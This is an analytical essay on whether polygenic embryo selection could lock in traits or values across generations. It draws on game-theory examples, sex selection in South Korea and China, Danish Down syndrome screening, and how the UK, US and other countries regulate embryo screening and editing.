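Genetic selection could also lock in the wrong morality. Persson and Savulescu point out that if the dominant values of the eighteenth century had been locked in, slavery would still exist. MacAskill proposes locking in only enough values, such as tolerance, to keep the others open to change. Persson and Savulescu reply that a tolerant society may let in movements that destroy tolerance.

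Parents would have little reason to choose moral enhancement. It would mainly benefit strangers, and an impartial child might give away the family's money. Many couples would pick a different embryo because of the same partiality that Persson and Savulescu want to reduce. A government could require parents to choose moral enhancement, but it would have the power over reproduction that Caplan fears, and its officials would be no less partial than the parents.

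## Whether competition and custom would keep the same choices in place

Couples could undo most of the genetic effects of embryo selection by selecting in the opposite direction, as long as the alleles they wanted were still common. But premise 5 would still hold if hardly anyone did so. Parents might keep selecting because they feared their child would fall behind others, or because screening had become so normal that few couples thought of refusing it.

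### A race that no family can leave alone

Competition matters most for positional traits, whose value to one person depends on how much of them other people have. Take height. Suppose that being taller than others is worth 10 units of well-being to a child, being shorter costs 10, and selection costs the family 3. (All the numbers are invented.)

| | Other families select | Other families don't select |
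|---|---|---|
| This family selects | −3 | +7 |
| This family doesn't select | −10 | 0 |

This family is 7 units better off if it selects, whatever the others do. The same is true of every other family, so they all select. Their children's height ranking stays much the same, and each family is 3 units worse off than if nobody had started. A family that stopped alone would fall from −3 to −10. They would all gain by agreeing to stop, but each would then be tempted to break the agreement.

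In *Stocking the Genetic Supermarket*, the philosophers Gyngell and Douglas (2014) call this a collective action problem, in which individually sensible choices make everyone worse off. They add costs the table leaves out. Taller people need more food and fuel, and larger buildings and vehicles, and most of that expense falls on people other than the parents who chose the embryo.

They also give reasons to expect the race for height to be limited. In the research they cite, height is associated with well-being among women only because taller women are healthier and earn more on average, so parents might select for it mainly in sons. Very tall people can also have heart problems and trouble finding a partner. The race would therefore stop at some height, though probably a greater one than people would have chosen together.

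A race would also begin only if selection were cheap relative to its benefit. If it cost 12 units instead of 3, a family would be worse off selecting, whether or not others did. With a score that explains 40% of the variance in height, the highest-scoring of five embryos should grow about 3.4 cm taller than the average one. Few fertile couples are likely to go through IVF and spend $15,000 or more for that. The competitive pressure is therefore weak now, but it would grow if IVG made it cheap to create large numbers of embryos.

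In *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*, Martschenko and Trejo quote Stephen Hsu, a co-founder of Genomic Prediction, who expected people to be interested in a tool that tripled their child's chance of getting into the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A modest gain in IQ could do this, because small shifts have the largest proportional effect at the extremes. If MIT admitted everyone with an IQ above 130, a gain of 7 points would raise a typical child's chance from about 2% to about 6%. But MIT has a limited number of places, so if every family bought the tool, the average child's chance would be no better than before.

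In the table, selecting is worth 7 units to a family whether all the others do it or none do. Competition of this kind would keep a common practice going, but it wouldn't make it spread faster as it became common. Custom might have that effect. Fechtel argues that once screening is on sale, even parents who would rather ignore it have to ask whether they are doing everything they should for their child. Martschenko and Trejo fear that people will come to see unselected children as inferior and expect less of them. That could happen even if the scores hardly worked, since stigma depends on what people believe about the scores.

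### Traits that also help other people

Intelligence and health fit the table less well than height does. Suppose a more intelligent child gains an extra 5 units that don't depend on anyone else, for instance by managing an illness better. If every family selects, each ends up at +2 instead of −3. The competition for university places is still wasteful, but everyone is better off than if nobody had selected.

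A trait can also benefit people outside the family, as when a clever child grows up to invent a vaccine. Parents may then select for it too little. If selection costs a family 3 units and benefits its own child by 2 and everyone else by 4 in total, no self-interested family will pay for it, although society would gain 3 units each time a family did. Anomaly and Johnson say that governments deciding what to subsidise would have to work out which traits help other people and which harm them, and that the answer depends partly on what other parents choose.

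This reply weakens the claim that competition would trap people in a choice they regret, but it doesn't show that the choice would be temporary. If higher intelligence made nearly everyone better off, few people would want to go back, and the change might last longer than a height race that everyone resented. Whether that counts as lock-in depends on whether the few who want to go back are right about something the majority can no longer appreciate.

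Some choices would harm the group even without competition. Gyngell and Douglas give the example of a variant of the *DARC* gene that protects against malaria but makes people more vulnerable to HIV. They imagine a population in which 5% of people get HIV and 3% get malaria. Every couple would sensibly choose protection against HIV, and malaria epidemics could then become severe. This problem would tend to correct itself, though slowly. Once malaria became the greater danger, couples would have a selfish reason to choose the variant that protects against it, but children already born would still lack that protection.

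Selection against depression has no such correction. Gyngell and Douglas cite research suggesting that people prone to depression are more analytical and solve problems differently, which may help a group that includes some of them. If most parents selected against depression, society might lose a useful way of thinking. The evidence that society would suffer is thin, and Gyngell and Douglas say only that such a loss is plausible. If it did occur, parents acting separately would be unlikely to reverse it, because no couple would choose a child more prone to depression for society's benefit.

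### Whether an advantage would stay in the same families

If only some families can pay, selection might preserve differences between classes. Nucleus's package of IVF and screening costs about $40,000, according to D'Agostino, and Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, does not cover IVF. Some people in the industry expect a lasting divide. D'Agostino quotes a partner at Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's investment firm and a backer of Nucleus, who said of embryo selection that "in the future, it's the trust fund". Herasight's in-house philosopher said that repeated selection could open an intelligence gap between the "genetically enhanced" and the "genetically unenhanced", and added, "There's going to be inequality." Both men benefit if customers believe the product is powerful, so their remarks are better evidence of how the industry sees its future than of what will happen.

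A gap would last only if the same families kept paying for selection in every generation or married among themselves, because marriage to outsiders would dilute it. Martschenko and Trejo suggest that selected people might look for partners who were also selected. That would slow the dilution, but it requires people to know and care how a partner's parents chose an embryo. Rich people already tend to marry each other for other reasons, so some selected people would marry each other even if nobody considered genes.

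Falling prices, the usual objection, might not close the gap between richer and poorer families. Nucleus's listed price dropped by about a third between mid-2025 and late 2026, and poorer families might eventually get the same test. *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (Sparrow, 2015) accepts that any particular enhancement would probably become cheaper, but compares the market to consumer electronics, where the price of an old feature falls while the newest device costs about the same. Richer families could then always buy something better.

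With current embryo selection, however, rich families could buy only a small advantage over other families who also used it. If everyone could afford ten embryos and the best genetic score for intelligence, a rich couple who made twenty embryos would gain only about 1.5 more IQ points. Even if their descendants did the same in every generation, their lead would never exceed 3 points as long as they married at random. A large, lasting gap would require poorer families to go without selection, or rich families to have much stronger methods, such as IVG or editing.

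A class that gained from selection might also use its money to protect its advantage through politics, by opposing public funding for everyone else or fighting any attempt to restrict the practice. Martschenko and Trejo note that wealthy technology founders, including Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, have already invested in the industry. But investors want customers, so they have more reason to lobby for wide, subsidised access than to keep selection for the rich. A ban might do more to keep it exclusive. Anomaly and Johnson argue that the richest parents would still get what they wanted abroad or on a black market, while everyone else went without.

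### Why each generation might be out of date

Rapid progress would threaten a genetic elite. The philosopher Sparrow points out that people can replace an old phone but can benefit from embryo selection only once, before birth. *Yesterday's Child* (Sparrow, 2019) extends the argument to gene editing. If methods improved quickly, children conceived in 2035 would have much better enhancements than those conceived in 2030, and children conceived in 2040 would have better ones still. Parents would never find the right moment to conceive, because waiting would always get them a child with better enhancements.

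Sparrow calls the result an "enhanced rat race". People now spend perhaps twenty or thirty years at their peak relative to others. In his scenario, that period shrinks to two or three years in their early twenties, after which employers prefer someone younger with newer genes. An elite selected in 2030 could not dominate for long, however much its parents had paid.

Sparrow's scenario is a good argument that no one cohort would keep its advantage, but a weaker argument that no class would. The same families could buy the newest version of the technology for each generation of children, so a family could stay ahead even though its older members fell behind. Fear of obsolescence would also give parents a stronger reason to keep selecting, which would make the practice more permanent while the selected traits changed.

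Sparrow's argument depends on very fast progress, in which an enhancement looks dated within five years and embarrassing within ten. He doubts that this will happen, but assumes it because people who expect genetic enhancement soon have to assume it too. A published reply, *Towards Realism about Genetic Enhancement* (2019), argues that progress will be slow, since researchers would have to wait for edited children to grow up before they knew whether a complicated change had worked. Trade-offs between traits would also make it hard to say which cohort was better. Danaher, in *Embracing Human Obsolescence*, takes the problem more seriously, but agrees with Sparrow that it doesn't settle the case against enhancement.

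The record of embryo selection so far supports the slower forecast. The expected gain from choosing among ten embryos has risen from about 3 IQ points in 2016 to about 7 now. Better polygenic scores would therefore give a selected child about 4 points more, on average, than one born ten years earlier, while two ordinary siblings typically differ by about 12. If Gwern's ceiling of about 9 points is right, better scores of this kind can add only about 2 more points, which is unlikely to make today's children obsolete.

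### Sex selection in China and South Korea

Parents in Asia have already used prenatal tests widely enough to change the sex ratios of whole populations. About 105 boys are normally born for every 100 girls. *Old Habits Die Hard?* (Yoo, Hayford and Agadjanian, 2016) lists three conditions for a much higher ratio, taken from the demographer Christophe Guilmoto: parents must strongly want sons, have few children, and have a way to learn the sex of a fetus. Japan also traditionally favoured sons, but its families had become small before the technology arrived, and its ratio stayed normal.

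In China, the state supplied the second condition when it limited most families to one child from 1980. It never told parents to have boys, as D'Agostino notes, but their separate choices left the country with over 30 million more men than women. The imbalance at birth has since eased but not disappeared, falling from about 118 boys per 100 girls in the 2010 census to about 111 in the 2020 census. The government relaxed its birth limits during that decade and had also campaigned against son preference, so it is hard to say how much of the fall came from a change in what parents wanted.

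South Korea's ratio rose almost as high as China's and then returned to normal. Tests for fetal sex became available in the early 1980s, when the average woman was having about two children, down from six in the early 1960s. In 1990, 116.5 boys were born for every 100 girls. If the number of boys was unaffected, about a tenth fewer girls were born than would otherwise have been. By 2013 the ratio had fallen to 105.3.

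The technology was still available and families had become even smaller, so the important change was in the desire for sons. Chung and Das Gupta (2007), in *Why is son preference declining in South Korea?*, found that this desire was already weakening while the sex ratio was still high. The ratio stayed high because better tests made it easier for parents who still wanted sons to act on that preference. They attribute nearly three quarters of the decline in son preference between 1991 and 2003 to changing norms across society, and the rest to growth in the number of educated people and city dwellers.

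Those norms had a practical basis. Eldest sons had traditionally supported their parents in old age, continued the family line and performed rites for the ancestors. As Koreans moved to cities and set up separate households, they needed sons less for these purposes. Women's college enrolment rose from 22.5% in 1980 to 74.3% in 2012, and in 2005 the state abolished a family system that had given the eldest son priority as head of the household.

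The government had also tried to stop sex selection directly by banning doctors from revealing a fetus's sex in 1987, but the sex ratio at birth didn't peak until three years later. The ban may have helped after that, though it can't explain why Koreans stopped wanting sons. In 2024 the Constitutional Court struck down what remained of the ban, according to The Korea Times' *Fetus gender test ban before 32 weeks of pregnancy ruled unconstitutional* (2024).

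A normal sex ratio at birth doesn't prove that sex selection has ended. In *Son Preference, Sex Selection and Economic Development*, Edlund and Lee (2013) found that higher-status parents had gone from being less likely than others to have sons to being more likely, which could mean that better-off couples were still choosing. Yoo and colleagues found that even in 2012, Korean women's plans for another child depended on the sex of the children they had. Among third and later children, the ratio was still 108 boys per 100 girls in 2013.

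More recent surveys suggest that the old preference for sons has reversed. The Korea Times' *Why Koreans increasingly prefer daughters over sons* (2026) reports that 58% of Koreans preferred sons and 10% preferred daughters in 1992. By 2024 the figures were 15% and 28%, and the preference for daughters was the strongest among 44 countries. In a 2026 survey, 73% of people aged 70 or over thought it important to have a daughter, and 50% thought it important to have a son. These people were in their mid-thirties or older in 1992, when most Koreans preferred sons, so at least some of them have probably changed their minds.

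Observers found this hard to foresee. In 2002, Das Gupta, Jiang and colleagues included South Korea among their three examples of persistence in *Why is Son Preference so Persistent in East and South Asia?* Five years later, the country's sex ratio at birth was nearly normal. A custom can look permanent shortly before it collapses, so any forecast that parents will always want the same thing deserves caution.

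South Korea is better evidence about custom than about competition, though. A family that wanted a son did not need him to outrank other people's sons, and a surplus of boys made it harder for each of them to find a wife. When parents stopped wanting sons, they could stop choosing them without putting their children at a disadvantage. Korean tutoring is closer to the height race, because places at leading universities go to the children with better results. Parents may resent the expense, but about four in five schoolchildren now receive some private tutoring. The government banned most of it in 1980, and the Constitutional Court overturned the ban in 2000.

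Korean couples only had to stop selecting boys for the sex ratio to return to normal, whereas a population that had selected for height would have to start choosing shorter embryos to return to its earlier average. The Korean case shows that millions of people can abandon a reproductive choice within a generation, but not that they would make the opposite choice to reverse its effects.

### Down syndrome screening in Denmark

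Since free screening began in Denmark in 2004, births of children with Down syndrome have stayed at about half their earlier level, roughly 30 a year instead of 60. The government did not tell anyone to end a pregnancy, D'Agostino points out, but most women did so after a follow-up test confirmed the condition.

Free, routine testing made the choice common, and it has since become neither more expensive nor less common. Competition had little to do with this, because couples who continue such a pregnancy aren't put at a disadvantage to their neighbours, although they may worry about care and support, or about what other people will think. A choice can therefore remain common for two decades just because most parents, deciding separately, keep making it.

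Twenty years is too short to call this permanent. South Korea took about 25 years to go from the first fetal sex tests to a nearly normal sex ratio. Danish parents could also change course within a year by continuing these pregnancies.

### What parents can learn from the result

Parents in all three countries could later check whether the test results were right. Ultrasound shows a fetus's sex with few errors, and the follow-up test for Down syndrome is highly accurate. Choosing an embryo by its polygenic score only changes the odds that the child will have a trait.

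This uncertainty, together with the price, should make embryo selection spread more slowly than sex selection did. Parents who badly wanted a son could be almost sure of getting one, whereas selecting embryos for giftedness only modestly raises the average outcome, so many parents will be disappointed. If enough of them say so, the custom might never become common.

Uncertainty could also keep a bad choice in place once it had become common. A couple never meet the children they might have had from their other embryos, so they can't tell whether the score helped. They may credit the company if their child is clever, or suppose that the others would have been worse if the child is ordinary. South Korean officials could see the surplus of boys in the birth statistics, but the effect of selecting for intelligence would be harder to detect. If 5% of births followed such selection, average IQ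 would rise by at most about a third of a point per generation, which ordinary changes in schooling could easily hide.

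## What laws and professional rules permit, and which would keep choices open

If competition or custom kept parents choosing the same traits, a government could intervene. Few governments have written rules for polygenic screening, so what a couple may do depends mostly on how older laws apply.

### The United States

No federal law restricts which traits a company may score or sets a minimum accuracy for the scores. *Designer Babies* (Rahim, 2024) called polygenic embryo screening unregulated in the US. This is truer of the scores than of the clinics and laboratories, which federal and state authorities oversee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Assisted Reproductive Technology Regulation and Oversight* (2026). The main federal law on clinical laboratories concerns the quality of their work, but a laboratory could read every embryo's DNA correctly and still sell a score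 that predicted nothing.

In 2024, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to extend its control over laboratory-developed tests, which are run by the same laboratory that designs them. Most genetic tests are of this kind (Congressional Research Service, 2022). Under a new rule, most laboratory-developed tests would have had to meet the FDA's requirements for medical devices within four years. In March 2025, a federal court in Texas held that such tests are not "devices" under the law and that the FDA had exceeded its authority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Laboratory-Developed Tests (LDTs)*. The agency did not appeal, and it withdrew the rule that September (AABB, *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule*, 2025). AABB, an association for blood banks and related therapies, had opposed the rule because of its cost to laboratories and patients.

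The bioethicist Henry Greely told D'Agostino that the most obvious place to regulate is the roughly 500 IVF clinics where doctors screen and transfer embryos, though the FDA has almost no experience with them. He thinks genetics laboratories would be even harder to regulate. If the FDA has no power over the laboratories, he said, no other federal body does.

### The United Kingdom

British law, by contrast, allows a clinic to test an embryo only for a purpose listed in the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*. For most diseases, the embryo must be at "particular risk" of a genetic abnormality. The regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), must also be satisfied that people with that abnormality run a significant risk of serious illness or disability. The HFEA approves conditions one at a time.

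The HFEA confirmed in September 2025 that polygenic screening fits none of the purposes for which UK law allows embryo testing. In *PGT-P is not lawful in the UK, is not supported by evidence*, HFEA chief executive Peter Thompson explains that the legal term "particular risk" means a known serious condition in the patients or their family. According to the NHS's Genomics Education Programme, a clinic that offered polygenic screening could lose its licence and face criminal charges.

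Progress Educational Trust's *UK couples sending embryo data to USA for PGT-P* reports a further reason from the HFEA's chair, Julia Chain, who said that polygenic screening assesses how likely a condition is instead of looking for its presence. But the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008 Explanatory Notes* give the example of a woman with breast cancer and a strong family history of it, who may have her embryos tested for sex to avoid passing the disease to a daughter. Choosing a boy also only lowers the likelihood of disease, so the distinction is less clear than it sounds. The better argument is that this family has an unusually high risk, while most couples who want polygenic scores do not.

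Some patients get around the ban by asking for the raw data from a permitted chromosome test, sending it to an American company, and then telling their British clinic which embryo they want. Herasight, one such company, confirmed that it had already worked with British couples, according to *UK IVF couples use legal loophole to rank embryos*, a Guardian report that Lead Pakistan republished. If Herasight's method of filling in sparse data works as well as the company says, almost any chromosome test could supply the data it needs.

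Cristina Hickman, who founded the Avenues clinic in London, says two of her patients did this. She argues in Progress Educational Trust's *Why I think PGT-P should be legalised in the UK* that data protection law entitles them to the data. Thompson replies that embryo data does not count as the patient's personal data if nobody can lawfully use it for treatment. He adds that a doctor who knowingly acts on the scores breaks the law, wherever the analysis took place.

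Even if Thompson is right about the law, it will be hard to enforce. Hickman points out that British clinics routinely ask patients which embryo they prefer, and patients need not give a reason. A couple can therefore use the score without mentioning it. Hickman wants Parliament to legalise scores for health only, with compulsory counselling. Her clinic might gain customers from that change, but her description of the loophole does not depend on whether it would.

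### Germany and South Africa

Germany's Embryo Protection Act is also strict. It allows genetic testing only if the parents' genes create a high risk of serious hereditary disease, or to detect damage that would probably end in miscarriage or stillbirth, so it does not allow testing embryos for predicted IQ.

In South Africa, parents may be free to use polygenic scores because the rules don't mention them. Sheetal Soni and Julian Savulescu, writing in the Hastings Center's *Polygenic Embryo Screening* soon after the first birth from polygenic screening, explain that the country's embryo screening regulations name only one trait, sex, which clinics may identify only for health reasons. They argue that parents' constitutional right to make decisions about reproduction allows them to request the scores, though a court could interpret the constitution differently.

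### What the professional bodies advise

On 8 December 2025, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) announced that polygenic screening was not ready for clinical use. The full opinion, *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)*, would allow it only in research supervised by an ethics board.

The opinion's first reason is that the evidence is weak. According to the opinion, scores account for only 5–10% of the variation in disease, which looks low beside the 22.9% that Nucleus's researchers reported for type 2 diabetes. Its warning about relative risk is stronger. Selection might cut a child's risk of type 1 diabetes by 35%, but only about 0.34% of Americans have the disease, so the absolute reduction would be 0.12 percentage points. About 830 couples would have to select this way to prevent one case.

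ASRM also fears that couples will reject healthy embryos or go through extra rounds of IVF in search of a better score. Couples can avoid rejecting healthy embryos by keeping them all and using the scores only to decide the order of transfer. The concern about extra rounds is harder to dismiss, because each round puts the woman through hormone treatment and surgery again.

The opinion repeats the objection that nobody can fully test the scores until selected children grow up. Waiting for that evidence would delay a heart disease score by about fifty years, so a fair standard would have to specify how much uncertainty patients may accept.

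ASRM says that doctors should not use the scores to select for traits such as height and intelligence, but declines to discuss the subject because it is "not within the scope of reproductive medicine". Its opinion therefore contains no detailed argument about the choices that matter most for trait lock-in. The opinion is also only advice, so American clinics can ignore it, and some still offer the tests.

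Other professional bodies had reached similar conclusions. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) pointed out in 2024 that standards for polygenic testing in adults had only just appeared and none existed for embryos. Progress Educational Trust notes that the European Society of Human Genetics called the practice unproven and unethical. The society objected that nobody had done clinical research on how well the scores work in embryos, and wanted a public debate about which traits are acceptable to select. The European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology agreed. Companies have since published much more evidence on accuracy, but it can't settle which traits are acceptable.

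### Heritable editing

American law is stricter about editing embryos than about selecting them. Congress attaches a condition, called a rider, to the FDA's annual budget. FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1* describes the version in the House bill for fiscal year 2027. It bars the FDA from spending money to receive any application to test a treatment that involves a deliberate heritable change to a human embryo, and it prevents any such application from taking effect. A trial can't lawfully start without an application in effect, so the rider effectively bans these trials. The bill reached the Senate on 8 June 2026, according to Daily Intake's *House Appropriations Committee Releases Report Explaining Subcommittee's Disposition to Food Law Topics* (2026).

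The rider doesn't stop privately funded laboratory work on embryos that nobody intends to transfer. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*, reports that Nucleus supported the Columbia experiments. Alexis Komor, who helped develop base editing, said the team may have broken a "gentleman's agreement" among scientists.

In 2025, a coalition of gene-therapy societies called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing. According to D'Agostino, they warned that selling such editing for enhancement or parental preference would echo the discredited ideas of eugenics.

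Companies have been looking for countries that might permit embryo editing. Preventive, a startup backed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explored the United Arab Emirates as a location. A 2023 law there restricts changes to human traits in embryos but allows genetic research aimed at disease, and nobody has yet tested where the boundary lies. Preventive says it wants to prevent serious hereditary disease and will not treat patients until it has shown the method to be safe.

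Greely estimates that a facility able to make a few embryo edits would cost a couple of million dollars, and he considers international regulation with real force almost impossible. He Jiankui served three years in prison under a Chinese law that did not directly address embryo editing. Where no law applies, Greely thinks there is little besides condemnation and ostracism to deter others.

### How the main proposals would affect lock-in

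The table matches each proposal to the premise of the lock-in argument that it would weaken most.

| Proposal | Premise it would weaken | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on non-medical traits | 1: parents can shift these traits | Families lose gains they want |
| Licensed trait list | 1, for every trait not on the list | One authority's mistakes affect everyone |
| Genomic liberty | 2: choices favour the same ideals | Competition continues |
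| Subsidised access | 3: a family's lead builds up | Public money and higher uptake |
| Disclosure of scores and weights | 2: choices favour the same ideals | Companies lose trade secrets |
| Follow-up registries | 5: people *will not* reverse course | Children's privacy, and decades of waiting |
| Stored genetic diversity | 5: people *cannot* reverse course | Upkeep for a benefit that may never come |

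A ban on selecting embryos for non-medical traits would do the most to slow a shift in the population's average. Suppose a quarter of couples would otherwise choose the best of ten embryos by IQ, and a ban cut this to 1% of couples, who went abroad. Average IQ would then rise by 0.07 points per generation instead of 1.75. But if the couples who went abroad were mostly rich, as Anomaly and Johnson expect, a ban could also widen the gap between families.

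A rule that allowed selection only against disease would also fail to prevent all selection for intelligence. If a permitted disease index correlated at 0.2 with an intelligence score among a couple's embryos (an invented figure), choosing the best of ten by the index would still add about 1.4 IQ points. People may also want to select for intelligence, since participants in Edmond Awad's survey avoided low IQ almost as strongly as heart disease. A company could describe the intelligence score as a test for risk of intellectual disability.

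Some conservatives want Congress to restrict more than trait selection. In the Heritage Foundation report *The False Promise of Polygenetic Risk Scores and Genetic Screening*, Waters, Graham and colleagues (2025) object to embryo screening itself, partly because they think it narrows genetic diversity. Selecting embryos by polygenic score barely changes the frequency of common alleles, so concern about diversity is a poor reason to ban the scores, though a better reason to monitor rare alleles with large effects.

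A much narrower ban could cover scores for obedience or political attitudes. It would weaken premise 4, that selection affects people's values, and parents would lose almost nothing, because no useful score of this kind exists. It would not restrain the government in Caplan's scenario, because that government would exempt itself.

### Genomic liberty

Under Benson-Tilsen's principle of genomic liberty, states should leave the great majority of genetic choices to parents. He argues only that most of these choices are not bad enough to justify stopping them by force, not that they are all good. Parents would have an equally strong right to refuse the technology, or to use it but leave alone any trait they choose.

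The principle does not protect choices that remove a core part of human nature, such as the capacity for fear or the need for other people. Benson-Tilsen does not go as far as saying that states should ban them. One critic replied that this position makes no sense, because a choice bad enough to lose the principle's protection should be illegal. The same critic called it child abuse for a blind couple to choose to have a blind child. Benson-Tilsen considers this a hard case but sees a moral difference between choosing a genome and injuring a living child.

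If governments respected genomic liberty, they could not run the state breeding programme that Caplan feared, and parents with unusual values could act on those values. Genomic liberty would do much less to limit competition, since a family that used its right to refuse would still fall behind if others selected for height.

Benson-Tilsen also accepts that some countries would almost certainly get ahead of others. He expects the gap to stay limited, because gains have a ceiling and other countries would see the results at about the same time. One reader worried that even a temporary gap would cause resentment between countries when they most need to cooperate. Another suggested keeping parents' genetic choices confidential. That could reduce stigma and make it harder for selected people to seek each other out as partners, but researchers would need special permission to study the results.

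### Who pays

Soni and Savulescu want governments to make screening available to everyone, so that its benefits don't depend on wealth. Subsidizing it would narrow the gap between families and make a genetic upper class less likely. But more people would use screening, which would make a shift in the whole population more likely. At 50% uptake, the population's average for a selected trait would move ten times as fast as at 5%.

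The cost of public funding depends on who qualifies. At Orchid's price for five embryos, a government would spend about $900 million a year to cover testing for the 72,000 American births that already involve IVF. Covering IVF and testing for every American birth would cost about $100 billion a year, even if each couple needed only one round. A government could fund only health scores, but it would have to decide which diseases to include.

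### Information and stored alleles

A far cheaper option would be to require companies to publish each score's weights, its accuracy in comparing siblings, the absolute change in risk, and how much each trait counts in the overall ranking. Couples could then see whose priorities they were following, and researchers could check whether competing companies had made the same mistakes. A record of old weights would also help later generations work out what their ancestors had selected. Companies would invest less in better scores if rivals could copy them, though a regulator could reduce this problem by giving only independent researchers access. An advertising body can object to a company's claims, as in the Nucleus case, but it can't make the company publish its weights.

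A registry that followed selected children could detect harm that nobody had predicted, which might persuade parents to choose differently, but it would be slow to find small effects. If selection raised the risk of bipolar disorder from 1.0% to 1.16%, as in Turley's estimate for education scores, researchers would need about 32,000 selected children to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, even if they knew the ordinary rate exactly. At 500 births a year, reaching that number would take more than 60 years, and researchers would then have to wait for the youngest children to grow up. If the risk doubled to 2%, about 1,000 children would be enough. A registry is therefore a good way to detect large harms, and families might accept it if it kept their names secret and let the children withdraw as adults.

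Stored samples would protect against the loss of alleles, but the law could make the samples hard to use. British clinics may store eggs, sperm and embryos for up to 55 years, or about two generations, so a longer-lasting bank would need a different rule. A permanent worldwide ban on heritable editing would block the fastest way to replace an allele in a whole population, but also the only way to restore a lost one from a computer record. A moratorium with an end date avoids this conflict but delays treatments that might prevent serious disease.

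### Whose values a trait list would impose

A list of licensed tests could itself narrow the range of values behind parents' choices. In Britain, Parliament has already gone beyond listing permitted tests and decided for some parents which life is better. Progress Educational Trust explains that clinics must not choose an embryo known to have a seriously disabling abnormality over one not known to have it. Deaf campaigners objected in 2008 that this rule would stop a Deaf couple from preferring a deaf child.

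UNESCO's bioethics committee opposes non-medical embryo selection because it thinks such selection threatens equal human dignity. It also worries that many separate choices could add up to a kind of eugenics. Gurcan (2024), in *Moral equality and reprogenetic autonomy in the genomic era*, replies that this idea of dignity depends on a view of human nature that reasonable people can reject. Gurcan would prohibit only choices that shorten the child's life or cause pain, are based on demeaning beliefs about a group, or express an unwillingness to love the child. Two of these limits require a regulator to know the parents' motives. None of them would stop millions of loving parents from all choosing the same trait, so they would do little to prevent lock-in.

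Companies in an unregulated market also influence parents' preferences, because they choose the traits and the default weights. As D'Agostino observes, Orchid and Nucleus set different limits on what they will screen for, so the company willing to go furthest sets the limit for the whole market. A couple can buy from another company or from none, a choice that a legal ban would take away. But they can't vote to change a company's default settings, and they may never learn what those settings are.

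A public list is at least visible, and legislators can change it. Hickman notes that Britain ended anonymity for new sperm and egg donors in 2005 and legalised mitochondrial donation, which uses a donor's egg to prevent certain inherited diseases, in 2015. But the embryo-testing rules still date largely from 2008, and the HFEA considers parts of the Act outdated. Parliament could make a trait list expire unless members voted to keep it. The American rider on editing already lapses unless Congress renews it each year, as it has since 2015.
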